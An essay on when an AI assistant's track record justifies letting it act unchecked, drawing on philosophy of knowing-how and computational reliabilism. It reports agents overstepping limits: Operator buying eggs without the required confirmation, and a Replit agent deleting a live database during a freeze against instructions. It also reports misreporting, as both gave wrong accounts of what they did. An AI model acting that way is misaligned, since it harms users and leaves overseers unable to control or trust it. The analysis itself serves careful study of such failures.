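# When a track record justifies relying on an AI assistant to act

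## What it means to rely on an assistant's actions

An AI assistant is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language and tries to carry them out. Early chatbots could only reply with text, but many current assistants also issue refunds, change code, order groceries and book travel. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such systems by their function of planning and executing sequences of actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. People who delegate these tasks mostly cannot inspect how the assistant gets from the request to the action, but they can see how earlier tasks turned out. They therefore have to judge when a record of good results justifies letting the assistant act.

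An assistant's underlying model only produces output such as text. It can act because a developer has connected it to tools, which are ordinary software, such as a function that looks up an order or one that sends a payment. When the model outputs a request to run a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This repeats until the task is done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an "agent", the usual word for an AI system that acts, by its access to tools.

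A customer might write to a shop that a lamp arrived broken. The assistant would look up the order, compare the complaint with the returns policy, send the refund amount to the payment service, and email the customer that the money is on its way. Nobody needs to have written down these steps beforehand. OpenAI says the agent it built into ChatGPT plans as it goes and chooses its own tools, so it can do the same task differently on different runs.

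### Advice and action

The shop's assistant could instead recommend a $40 refund and leave the owner to decide whether to pay it. An error in advice does no harm until a person acts on it, which gives that person a chance to catch it. People do act on bad advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent failures a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. An assistant that acts can remove the chance to catch an error, because the owner may learn of the refund only after the money has gone.

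An assistant that acts can also fail in more ways than one that only advises. It can leave its user worse off than if it had never started, while bad advice does the shop no harm if the owner ignores it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents in general can change data or cause irreversible side effects while failing at their task.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, ran into both situations within about a week in early 2025. He was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser, for a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. He asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan in his Comcast account, and it reported one at $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68, so the price looked too low to him, and he checked the browser window. The page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan, and Operator had missed the minus sign. When he asked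 for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Fowler lost nothing by the mistake, because he knew his current bill and could check the page before anything happened to his account.

Fowler also asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered to his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery services, and he did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. He said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, he got a credit card alert on his phone for the purchase of a dozen eggs. The eggs cost $13.19, plus a tip, a priority fee and charges for delivery, service and a bag.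 The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the total at $31.43 and notes that the user had asked for a price comparison and authorised no purchase.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible step, including purchases, but it didn't ask this time. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests a weakness in the safeguard. If the assistant has to recognise which steps need confirmation, the safeguard depends partly on the system it is meant to restrain.

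### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software for people who describe what they want. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change in the systems in use. The agent wrote afterwards that it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

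The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, the function that restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it. Operator had also misreported its result, giving Fowler a total of $19.68 for the eggs. Fowler learned the truth from a card alert, and Lemkin learned it from the database itself. An assistant's account of its actions comes from the same system that took them, and it can be wrong in the same way.

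Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans and discusses. None of them requires the agent to make fewer mistakes. The separation keeps the agent away from live data, rollback makes its mistakes easier to undo, and the planning mode limits it to giving advice.

Such cases have continued even as models have improved. According to the founder of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses, a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and the associated backups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to a single command. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even a routine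 request can lead to a large loss. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the assistant also deleted a year of lecture notes. Users of ChatGPT's agent can interrupt it and take over the browser at any time, according to an AARP guide to the technology, but they can't interrupt an action that finishes before they notice it.

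These stories show that such failures happen but not how often, since the press doesn't report it when an assistant renumbers the pages correctly. Usage data give some background. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through the company's public interface. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These are a model's estimates about one company's traffic, and most of the actions are small. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which a refund assistant might send with every case it closes.

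The share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study. People also loosen their control as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%, although they also interrupt it more often while it works. Many of these users presumably judge the assistant by what it has done so far, as Fowler and Lemkin had to.

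### Reliance, trust and opacity

Relying on an assistant means acting, or letting it act for you, because you expect it to succeed. People rely on chairs and the weather in this sense, but many philosophers would deny that they trust either, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Trust is reliance plus what *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) calls an "extra factor", which different accounts identify with goodwill, responsibility or commitment. A friend who gives away your secret has betrayed you, not merely disappointed you as a failed light bulb would.

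The shop owner can leave open whether it makes sense to trust a machine in this fuller sense, and decide only whether to rely on the assistant for the next refund. Reliance also depends on the task. An owner might rely on the assistant for a plain refund in dollars but not for a disputed one in yen, just as a patient may sensibly go to a physician for a prescription and to somebody else for car repairs.

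One way to justify expecting an assistant to succeed would be to examine its internal process, meaning whatever happens in the system between the request and the action. This includes an enormous number of arithmetical operations inside the model, along with any intermediate text it produces. The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard term for the difficulty of doing this. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know at that time all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. Humphreys says that which steps these are depends on the kind of process, and that even in a mathematical proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count.

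Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. A process can be less opaque to the engineer who built the assistant than to the shop owner, and less opaque after a week of study. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are so intricate and fast that even a team of people could not, in practice, redo or follow them. The description also fits language models. The owner usually has no access to the model's internals, and even a developer with full access could not follow every operation behind one refund.

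The owner may be able to see some of the process in a good log, which lists the order that the assistant looked up, the tool it called and the amount it sent. Such a log would have shown Fowler the purchase. But the owner can't learn from it which words in the customer's message led to the amount, or whether a slightly different message would have led to another. Asking the assistant doesn't help much either. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it attributed its conduct to "panicking" at empty query results. That account came from the same system that was wrong about the rollback, and nothing in the episode shows that it describes what happened inside the system.

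So the owner usually has to judge the assistant by its results. A system's track record is its known successes and failures on past tasks. Humphreys mentions an older dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that its display is accurate. Some people, including defenders of a view called computational reliabilism, think outside evidence of reliability can be enough. On their view, a track record could justify relying on an opaque system.

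### The refund assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant has handled 200 refunds with no known error. Of these, 190 were ordinary refunds, in which the customer returned one item and got the full price back in the shop's own currency. The other 10 were unusual, such as partial refunds and refunds in a foreign currency. Until now the owner has checked each refund before the money went out. Should the assistant handle the next request unchecked?

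There may be errors the owner doesn't know about. A customer who gets too little will probably complain, but one who gets too much may well keep quiet, so if the owner checked the refunds hastily, the 200 successes could include a few overpayments. Even a record with no errors would leave the owner with several questions to answer, which are easy to confuse with one another.

Two hundred refunds without a known error are good evidence that the assistant can handle at least ordinary refunds, and the owner can have that evidence without any theory of how the assistant works.

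A run of 200 successes should be stronger evidence of reliability than a run of 20, but an assistant that rarely makes mistakes could produce either. The owner needs a rough estimate of how high the error rate could be even when the record shows no errors.

It also matters how well the evidence fits the case. If the next customer wants a partial refund in yen, the 190 ordinary refunds may be weak evidence of how the assistant will handle it. Perhaps only the 10 unusual ones are relevant, or only the two or three of those that involved a foreign currency.

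An assistant that is able to carry out a task may still not do what was asked. Operator completed an online checkout when Fowler had asked only for a price, and the Replit agent deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing. A refund assistant might process every payment correctly and still grant refunds that the owner's policy rules out.

Finally, it matters how much harm an error would do. An unnecessary refund on a $15 mug is a nuisance. A misplaced decimal point on a $1,500 order is worse, especially if the customer has closed the account by the time anyone notices. With the same track record and the same chance of error, the owner could reasonably let the mug refund go through unchecked but review the large order first.

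## Knowing how, and why we judge helpers by their results

The shop owner has 200 refunds to go by but doesn't know how the assistant produced them. Most people are in the same position with their plumber or hairdresser, and they don't find it strange. Philosophers call the practical knowledge such helpers have "knowing how", as in knowing how to swim, play the piano or stop a leak. They contrast it with "knowing that", as in knowing that Turin is in Italy.

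Gilbert Ryle made the contrast famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the "intellectualist legend", his name for the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument, that this view leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires first considering some truth about what to do. A person can also consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. To do it intelligently, the person would first have to consider another truth, and so on, so nobody could ever start. Ryle also remarked that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as the player heard them.

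Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view, intellectualism, in 2001. On their account, you know how to swim if you know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. They answer the regress by noting that people use much of what they know without deliberately considering it first, as a driver does when braking at a red light. Opponents object that such knowledge isn't enough. If an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner "you could swim that way too", the beginner who believes it would still drown. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner doesn't know this truth in the practical manner that knowing how requires, but critics find the idea of a practical manner obscure. The dispute is still open, although Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, notes that many philosophers on both sides think you know how to do something only if you can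 do it intentionally.

### Apprentices and clients

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, and what a concept that met this need would look like. For example, a villager who hasn't been north for some time may want to know whether there is a wolf there. Other people may have been there, but they may be mistaken or lying. Craig calls someone in this position an inquirer. The inquirer needs to pick out good informants, and Craig thought the concept of knowledge serves this purpose.

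For knowing how, Craig proposed a parallel figure, the apprentice, who wants to learn to do something. An apprentice needs a teacher, who may explain the task or demonstrate it. On this view, people care who knows how to do something because they want to learn from that person.

Hawley (2011), in *Knowing How and Epistemic Injustice*, pointed out that this leaves out a very common situation. Someone who calls a plumber wants the drains fixed, not a lesson. They may even know how to fix the drains but be too busy or too lazy to do it. Hawley called this the client's situation. A. W. Moore had raised a similar doubt in 1997, when he asked whether looking for someone reliable isn't more basic than looking for a reliable instructor. The shop owner, who knows how to issue a refund and uses the assistant to save time, is a client in Hawley's sense.

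Habgood-Coote, in *What's the Point of Knowing how?*, argues that we use the concept of knowing how both to find people to learn from, which he calls Pooling Capacities, and to find people who can do things for us or with us, which he calls Mutual Reliance. For example, if you ask for someone to teach you the recorder and a friend says Parzifal knows how to play it, you will gather that Parzifal could teach you. If you need a trombone part for a recording and the friend says Trenton knows how to play the trombone, you will gather that Trenton could play it for you.

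However, the two jobs call for different people. Many skilled people can't explain what they do, and some research suggests that the more skilled people are, the worse they are at explaining it. Demonstration doesn't always help either. For example, nobody learns to wiggle their ears by watching someone else do it. Conversely, people who can't do something can sometimes teach it, as Hawley (2010) observed in *Testimony and Knowing How*.

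Habgood-Coote takes an example of this from the philosopher Jeff King. Pat has taught complex ski stunts for 20 years, and some of his students have won international medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. In a survey by Bengson, Moffett and Wright, over 90% of participants said that Pat knows how to do them. Habgood-Coote suspects that this answer depends on what people imagine they want from Pat. He thinks it would be natural to say that Pat doesn't know how if the story included a film-maker looking for someone to perform the stunts. Habgood-Coote didn't test this conjecture.

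The golfer Kimberly Kim is the opposite case. She became the youngest winner of the US Women's Amateur after finishing a round with three birdies, playing each of the last three holes in one stroke under par. Asked how she had done it, she told an interviewer she had no idea and said, "I just hit the ball and it went good." Three birdies in a row were hardly a fluke for a player of her standard, so anyone looking for a golfer would say that she knows how, although someone who wanted a golf teacher would have reason to deny it.

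Habgood-Coote concludes that "knowing how" is an inconsistent concept, which people apply by two rules that give conflicting answers. He thinks this is tolerable in everyday speech, but that philosophers should separate knowing how to do something from knowing how to teach it. Pat then knows how to teach the stunts but not how to do them, while Kim knows how to make birdies but not how to teach others to make them. Since teaching is itself a task, looking for a teacher becomes one case of looking for someone to rely on. He admits that the choice of this division is somewhat arbitrary.

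The division is still useful to the shop owner. An assistant that writes an excellent guide to refunds for new staff has shown that it can write guides, but the owner needs separate evidence that it can issue refunds correctly. Habgood-Coote adds that a client needs the helper to be committed to doing the job, which competence doesn't guarantee.

### Evidence upstream and downstream

A client who isn't going to learn a skill still needs evidence of who has it. Neil Levy, building on Hawley, distinguishes two kinds. Upstream indicators concern how a person acquired their knowledge or skill, such as whether they were in a position to see what happened or had a reliable source. Downstream indicators are found in the person's performance.

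Cath, in *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, illustrates the difference with two housemates. Stephanie asks Katrina whether there is milk in the fridge, and Katrina correctly says that there is. Stephanie then asks whether Katrina knows how to juggle, and Katrina juggles for a good while. If Stephanie later found out that Katrina tends to form her beliefs about milk by wishful thinking, she could reasonably doubt that Katrina knew about the milk, even though Katrina was right. A similar discovery about how Katrina came to juggle would matter little, because Stephanie has watched her juggle, and that is very hard to do by accident.

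Luck in acquiring a skill also seems to matter less than luck in acquiring a belief. In another of Cath's examples, Charlie wants to change a light bulb and looks it up in a manual. A disgruntled author filled the manual with wrong instructions, but a computer error at the printer's happened to replace the entry on light bulbs with a correct one in Charlie's copy alone. Most philosophers would deny that Charlie knows that this is the way to change a bulb, because his belief is true only by luck. Cath argues that he nevertheless knows how to change one. Levy argues that this is because Charlie is now in a state that will guide him to success whenever he tries, which is what a client cares about.

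Not everyone accepts this verdict. Stanley replies that a similar story about knowing where to find a light bulb produces the same intuition, although knowing where something is seems plainly to be a kind of knowing that. If so, the intuition can't show that knowing how differs from knowing that. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard also deny that Charlie knows how in the original story, but they accept that he would know how if he had happened to pick the one accurate manual from a shelf of fakes. For a client, though, it matters little who is right, because Charlie will change the bulb in either case.

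The same goes for false beliefs about one's own skill. Ball players often think they keep their eyes on the ball throughout its flight, but their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times, and this is part of how they catch it. They still know how to catch, and a captain choosing a fielder would look at their catches rather than their theory.

Luck in the performance itself does matter. Charlie's luck was over once he had read the page, but someone who defuses a bomb by guessing which wire to cut was lucky in the act, and it would be a mistake to send for them for the next bomb. So a client can ignore how a helper became competent but still has to ask whether the successes came from competence. Several successes in a row are better evidence of that than one, particularly in a task that is hard to get right by chance.

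The client also has to be able to recognise good work. It is easy to notice that a leak has stopped, but harder to judge how well a musician plays, even for experts. Hawley discusses a finding by Goldin and Rouse that orchestras selected significantly more women after they made auditions anonymous. The earlier panels had also heard the candidates play, which suggests that prejudice affected how they judged the performances. A refund is easier to judge than a violin solo, because the owner can compare the amount with the order and the policy.

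### Success under normal circumstances

A client wants to know what the helper would do next time. Hawley proposed in 2003 roughly that someone who knows how to do something would reliably succeed at it under normal circumstances if they tried. On this view, knowing how depends on what would happen in a suitable situation, even if the person isn't in one now.

Philosophers have tested Hawley's condition on people who seem to keep their knowledge but lose their ability. Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who loses her arms in an accident. Paul Snowdon imagines a cook who knows how to make Christmas pudding when an explosion destroys the world's sugar. Neither seems to have forgotten anything. Both still meet the condition, because the pianist would succeed if she had arms and the cook would succeed if there were sugar.

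A harder case comes from John Bengson and Marc Moffett. Louis knows a method for working out any digit of pi and how to apply it, but some digits are so far along that no human could ever reach them. Bengson and Moffett say that Louis knows how to find even these, although there are no normal circumstances in which he would succeed. Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, argues that their counterexample does not refute the view it is aimed at. A client can treat Louis much as Habgood-Coote treats Pat, as a good person to ask about the method but no use for finding one of those digits.

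The condition helps the refund assistant's owner interpret its failures. If a refund fails because the payment service is down, the failure is like the missing sugar and is weak evidence about the assistant's competence. The customer still doesn't get the money, so the owner may need another arrangement for such days. It is harder to say which circumstances are normal for an assistant, and the answer depends on which past tasks resemble the next one.

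Reliable success may be necessary for knowing how, but Hawley also gave an example to show it isn't sufficient. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but Susie taps on the cigarette packet without noticing whenever she smokes, and the tapping annoys him. Her attempts reliably succeed, yet most philosophers would say she doesn't know how to annoy Joe, because she is wrong about how she does it and so doesn't annoy him intentionally.

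An accomplice who wanted Joe annoyed could rely on Susie for as long as she kept tapping. If she switched to a soft packet that made no noise, she would start to fail, and the accomplice could not have foreseen this from her own account of her success. Similarly, a language model can succeed reliably while its own account of its success gives no sign of when it would fail.

### Explaining and succeeding

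In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether language models that act successfully also explain their success correctly. The model received measurements from a computing task, gave an explanation of what was limiting performance, chose one change from a fixed set and received the result. Each trial repeated this cycle ten times. An action counted as successful if the outcome improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 served as a check.

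In one task, the model tried to make small numerical programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. The available measurements only roughly indicate what happens inside the processor. The model's actions succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41% of the time. With one program, it tried to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor doesn't find the data it needs in its fast local memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have produced the gain.

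In the other task, the model adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network and could see directly how the training was going. The pattern was reversed, with 90% of the explanations correct but only 60% of the actions successful. In one case the model correctly recognised that a change of training method had made the training unstable, but it chose a remedy that didn't work, and a standard measure of the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

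The two tasks differ in several ways besides how much the model could observe, and Chacón Sartori claims only that such reversals can happen. The score for explanations is imprecise, by an estimated 10 to 15 percentage points according to Chacón Sartori, because a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. The 72% may depend heavily on the set-up, because average action success on the compiler programs peaked at 33% in a side experiment that varied how many earlier attempts the model could see. The experiments ended in January 2026, and newer models may do better. Even so, imprecise scoring alone is unlikely to explain gaps of about 30 points in opposite directions.

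In the compiler task the model was a bit like Kim, who could do something that she couldn't explain, and in the training task it was more like Pat. But unlike Kim, who said that she had no idea how she had done it, the model always supplied an explanation. The format that Chacón Sartori required made its wrong explanations as orderly as its right ones, so an owner can't tell them apart by how well they read.

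Even an explanation that matches the results may be a poor guide to performance. When Chacón Sartori switched on the models' extended reasoning modes, which let them work through a problem for longer before answering, mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but performance didn't improve. The standard model had the most mismatches and also achieved the largest speed-up. A client who chose between these models by the accuracy of their explanations would have picked the one that performed worse.

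Chacón Sartori also concludes that people shouldn't rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. This is sound advice, but it's doubtful that it applies to the compiler task. On Chacón Sartori's own account, the model's actions succeed because its training gave it rules of thumb that work. That makes it more like Charlie with his accurate page than like someone guessing at wires, and its actions can be competent rather than lucky even when its explanation of them is wrong.

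A false explanation of an assistant's success can mislead the owner about when that success will stop. Suppose a refund assistant says it approves refunds only when the item came back within 30 days, when in fact it approves any request that includes an order number. It will make no mistakes as long as every customer who writes has returned the item in time. An owner who believes the explanation will expect the assistant to refuse the first late return, but it will pay the refund if the request includes an order number. The owner would have been better off with no explanation and a habit of checking unfamiliar cases.

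An assistant that explains problems well but acts badly can still be useful to an owner who wants advice. It might correctly identify why refunds are going out late and leave the owner to choose a solution. But its good diagnoses give the owner no reason to let it carry out the solution itself.

### Whether the assistant knows anything

An assistant that gets things right without being able to say how may still know something. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. For tacit knowledge, Davies also requires a certain kind of cause inside the system.

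Budding explains his conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network's inputs and outputs must have meanings, which these do. One shared internal mechanism must handle all the sentences that rest on the same fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. The sentences about the Eiffel Tower must also share some internal property that directs them to the shared mechanism.

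Davies thought that neural networks of the relevant kind fail the last condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts, such as "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process related sentences.

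Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who looked for where a language model stores a fact and then edited that fact. After they changed the location of the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model's output also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit should have changed only one of them. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, since a system might have such a mechanism without the concepts or beliefs that philosophers usually require for knowledge.

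Even if Budding is right, her evidence is only about knowledge of facts. A model could have tacit knowledge that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and still refund the wrong amount, much as Ryle's stupid player could learn every truth about the game and still play badly.

The owner may not need to decide whether the assistant knows how to handle refunds. Philosophers who disagree about whether Charlie knows how to change a light bulb still agree about what will happen if he tries. On Habgood-Coote's account, clients use the concept of knowing how to find people they can rely on. An owner who can identify a reliable assistant by its refunds has already achieved that purpose. Asking whether the assistant knows how would also raise the question of whether a program can do anything intentionally, and the answer wouldn't change how many refunds it gets right.

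The strongest objection is that a client who looks only at results may not be able to identify a reliable assistant. In *Fake knowledge-how*, Carter and Navarro argue against Hawley that people can fake knowing how just as they can fake knowing that, even when a performance succeeds. A pianist who mimes to a recording gives the audience a flawless concert. The same problem can arise with an assistant that doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One that paid back the listed price every time would have handled all 190 of the shop's ordinary refunds correctly, so its record on them would be identical to that of an assistant that applied the policy.

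When clients hire people, they can rely on long experience of which human skills usually go together. A plumber who has fixed a dozen different leaks can usually fix the next one, and will often say so when a job is too hard. Chacón Sartori notes that a doctor who can diagnose a disease but can't treat it knows this and can refer the patient to someone else, whereas the model recommended remedies with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work. Operator could find a price rise in the fine print but miss a minus sign, a combination most people wouldn't expect from a human helper.

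This objection shows that the owner has to care what produces the assistant's successes, because the owner needs some reason to think it will go on producing them. Calling it knowledge wouldn't supply that reason, but the owner can look for one without examining the system's internal workings. An assistant that always refunded the listed price would get any partial refund wrong, and the shop's 10 unusual refunds included some partial ones, with no known error. But if no customer has yet sent anything back late, those refunds don't rule out an assistant that approves every request with an order number. The owner could check by sending the assistant a few invented late returns, which would be more informative than asking it to explain the policy.

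## Justifying reliance without seeing inside the system

The shop owner needs some reason to think that the assistant will keep getting refunds right, and can't find one by following its calculations. That may not matter according to process reliabilism, a well-known theory of justification that Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. If you see a cup on the table in good light, you are justified in believing it is there, because eyesight usually produces true beliefs in those conditions. If you believe your lottery ticket will win because you need the money, you aren't justified, even if the ticket wins.

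You can be justified in believing what you see without knowing how eyesight works and, on Goldman's theory, without even knowing that it is reliable. Philosophers call such theories externalist, because what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness. On this theory, the owner of an opaque assistant may believe its results if it is reliable, but the owner still has to find out whether it is.

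### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). In their version, computational reliabilism, a belief about a simulation's result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. Schmidt and Blatt point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that Durán and Formanek also expect people who use the results to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Goldman's theory does not require this.

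Durán and Formanek named four sources of such reasons. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) later applied them to medical AI. The first is verification and validation. Verification compares a program's output with solutions known to be correct, and validation compares it with real-world data. The owner could verify the assistant on invented orders with refunds worked out by hand, and validate it against the refunds an experienced employee paid in real cases.

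Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of something like a poor simplification. The owner might change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, and see whether the amount changes. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations concerns the methods used to build the system, since programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't. Expert knowledge covers the judgements of people competent to assess the system. The shop's 200 refunds belong mostly under validation, so the assistant's own track record is only part of the evidence that counts under the theory.

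According to Durán and Formanek, the benefit of reliability is that the next results are more likely to be good if a reliable process produced the earlier ones than if an unreliable process got them right by luck.

The theory has changed since then. The preprint *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended it to machine learning and called an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. The published chapter, *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, and to achieve this its developers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with "a range of reliability indicators". Durán uses "true" loosely to include outputs that are good enough for the purpose at hand. Unlike "algorithm",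 the term "algorithmic system" includes the people and practices around the program.

A reliability indicator is any method, measurement, practice or expert competence that counts as evidence that the system is reliable. Durán sorts these indicators into three types.

Indicators of technical performance include error rates, testing and the handling of data. For example, developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients with the same form of it. Durán also gives a case in which such indicators were bad, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to interpret them, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed. An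 inspector could have noticed most of these problems without following the software's calculations.

The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how far a system builds on established knowledge. Researchers used the BenevolentAI system, which contained a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that identifies the same drug by data analysis alone. In his view, researchers would have less justification for believing the twin's suggestion, at least until they had compared it with what else they knew and run clinical trials.

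The third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, includes debating a system's outputs and trying to replicate them. After the baricitinib result came out, the physician Ennio Favalli warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be particularly dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team behind the result accepted this limit, and later research supported the drug's use for other patients.

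Durán had science in mind, so the last two types fit a shop only loosely. The owner might ask whether the assistant works from the shop's actual returns policy and order records, and whether accountants or other shops have examined its refunds. Durán admits that the theory doesn't yet include a way to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them, so an owner whose assistant has excellent test results but no outside scrutiny can't use it to decide whether to rely on the assistant.

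### Why a good record isn't the same as reliability

Durán's unpublished manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* described the theory as frequentist, which ties reliability to how often a system succeeds. In the later chapter, Durán says reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" and prefers to treat it as a propensity. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a method is reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if they came up.

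Reliability and a good track record don't always go together. A new thermometer from a good factory is already reliable, though it has no track record. A clock that stopped at twelve has a perfect record with someone who only looks at it at noon. That record is accurate, but it covers only noon and gives no evidence of what the clock would show at three.

On this view, the owner's 200 refunds and the assistant's responses to invented requests are both evidence of reliability, and the variety of the past requests matters as well as their number.

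Durán says that the choice between frequency and propensity makes no difference to the chapter's argument, and one of his remarks suggests he still thinks partly in terms of frequency. He writes that if failures continue over time, the propensity shifts and the algorithm becomes unreliable. But if nobody has changed the system or the tasks, repeated failures show that the algorithm was unreliable all along, and that its earlier record was lucky or too narrow.

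It is also hard to say which range of cases is appropriate, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. A system may be reliable only in some settings. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it did well in the United States, although journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

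### The face classifier

Durán's main example of a good score that justifies nothing comes from a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had a conviction or were wanted by the police. The network used only facial features, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

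The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of the chance that it ranks a random face from the criminal set above a random face from the other set. Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, which is not strictly what it measures, but the result looks impressive either way.

A network can do well by memorising its training examples. To rule this out, Wu and Zhang retrained their network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as a coin toss. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing, and the accuracy held up when they later retrained the network.

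This is more testing than most shop owners would do, and Durán still concludes that Wu and Zhang were not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal. He argues that high accuracy is fairly easy to manufacture, because developers choose the data and the settings. More importantly, whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime. Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move.

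The comparison with Ptolemy doesn't quite work for someone who only wants results. A sailor who needed to know where Mars would be next month could have relied on Ptolemy's model, however wrong it was about the heavens. If the face classifier's predictions were as reliable, a police force could use it without caring about its scientific merits.

But there are good reasons to think it isn't like that. The test with random labels shows that the network found a real difference between the two sets of photos, but that difference may have come from how the sets were put together rather than from anything to do with crime. The labels are also unreliable, because they record who had been caught or was under suspicion, and some people with no convictions have committed crimes.

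Even a network that classified 95% of each group correctly would perform badly if police used it on the public. About 40% of the people in the photos belonged to the criminal group. Suppose instead that police used the network on 10,000 people, of whom 100 belonged to that group. It would correctly flag 95 of those 100 but also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six people it flagged would be innocent.

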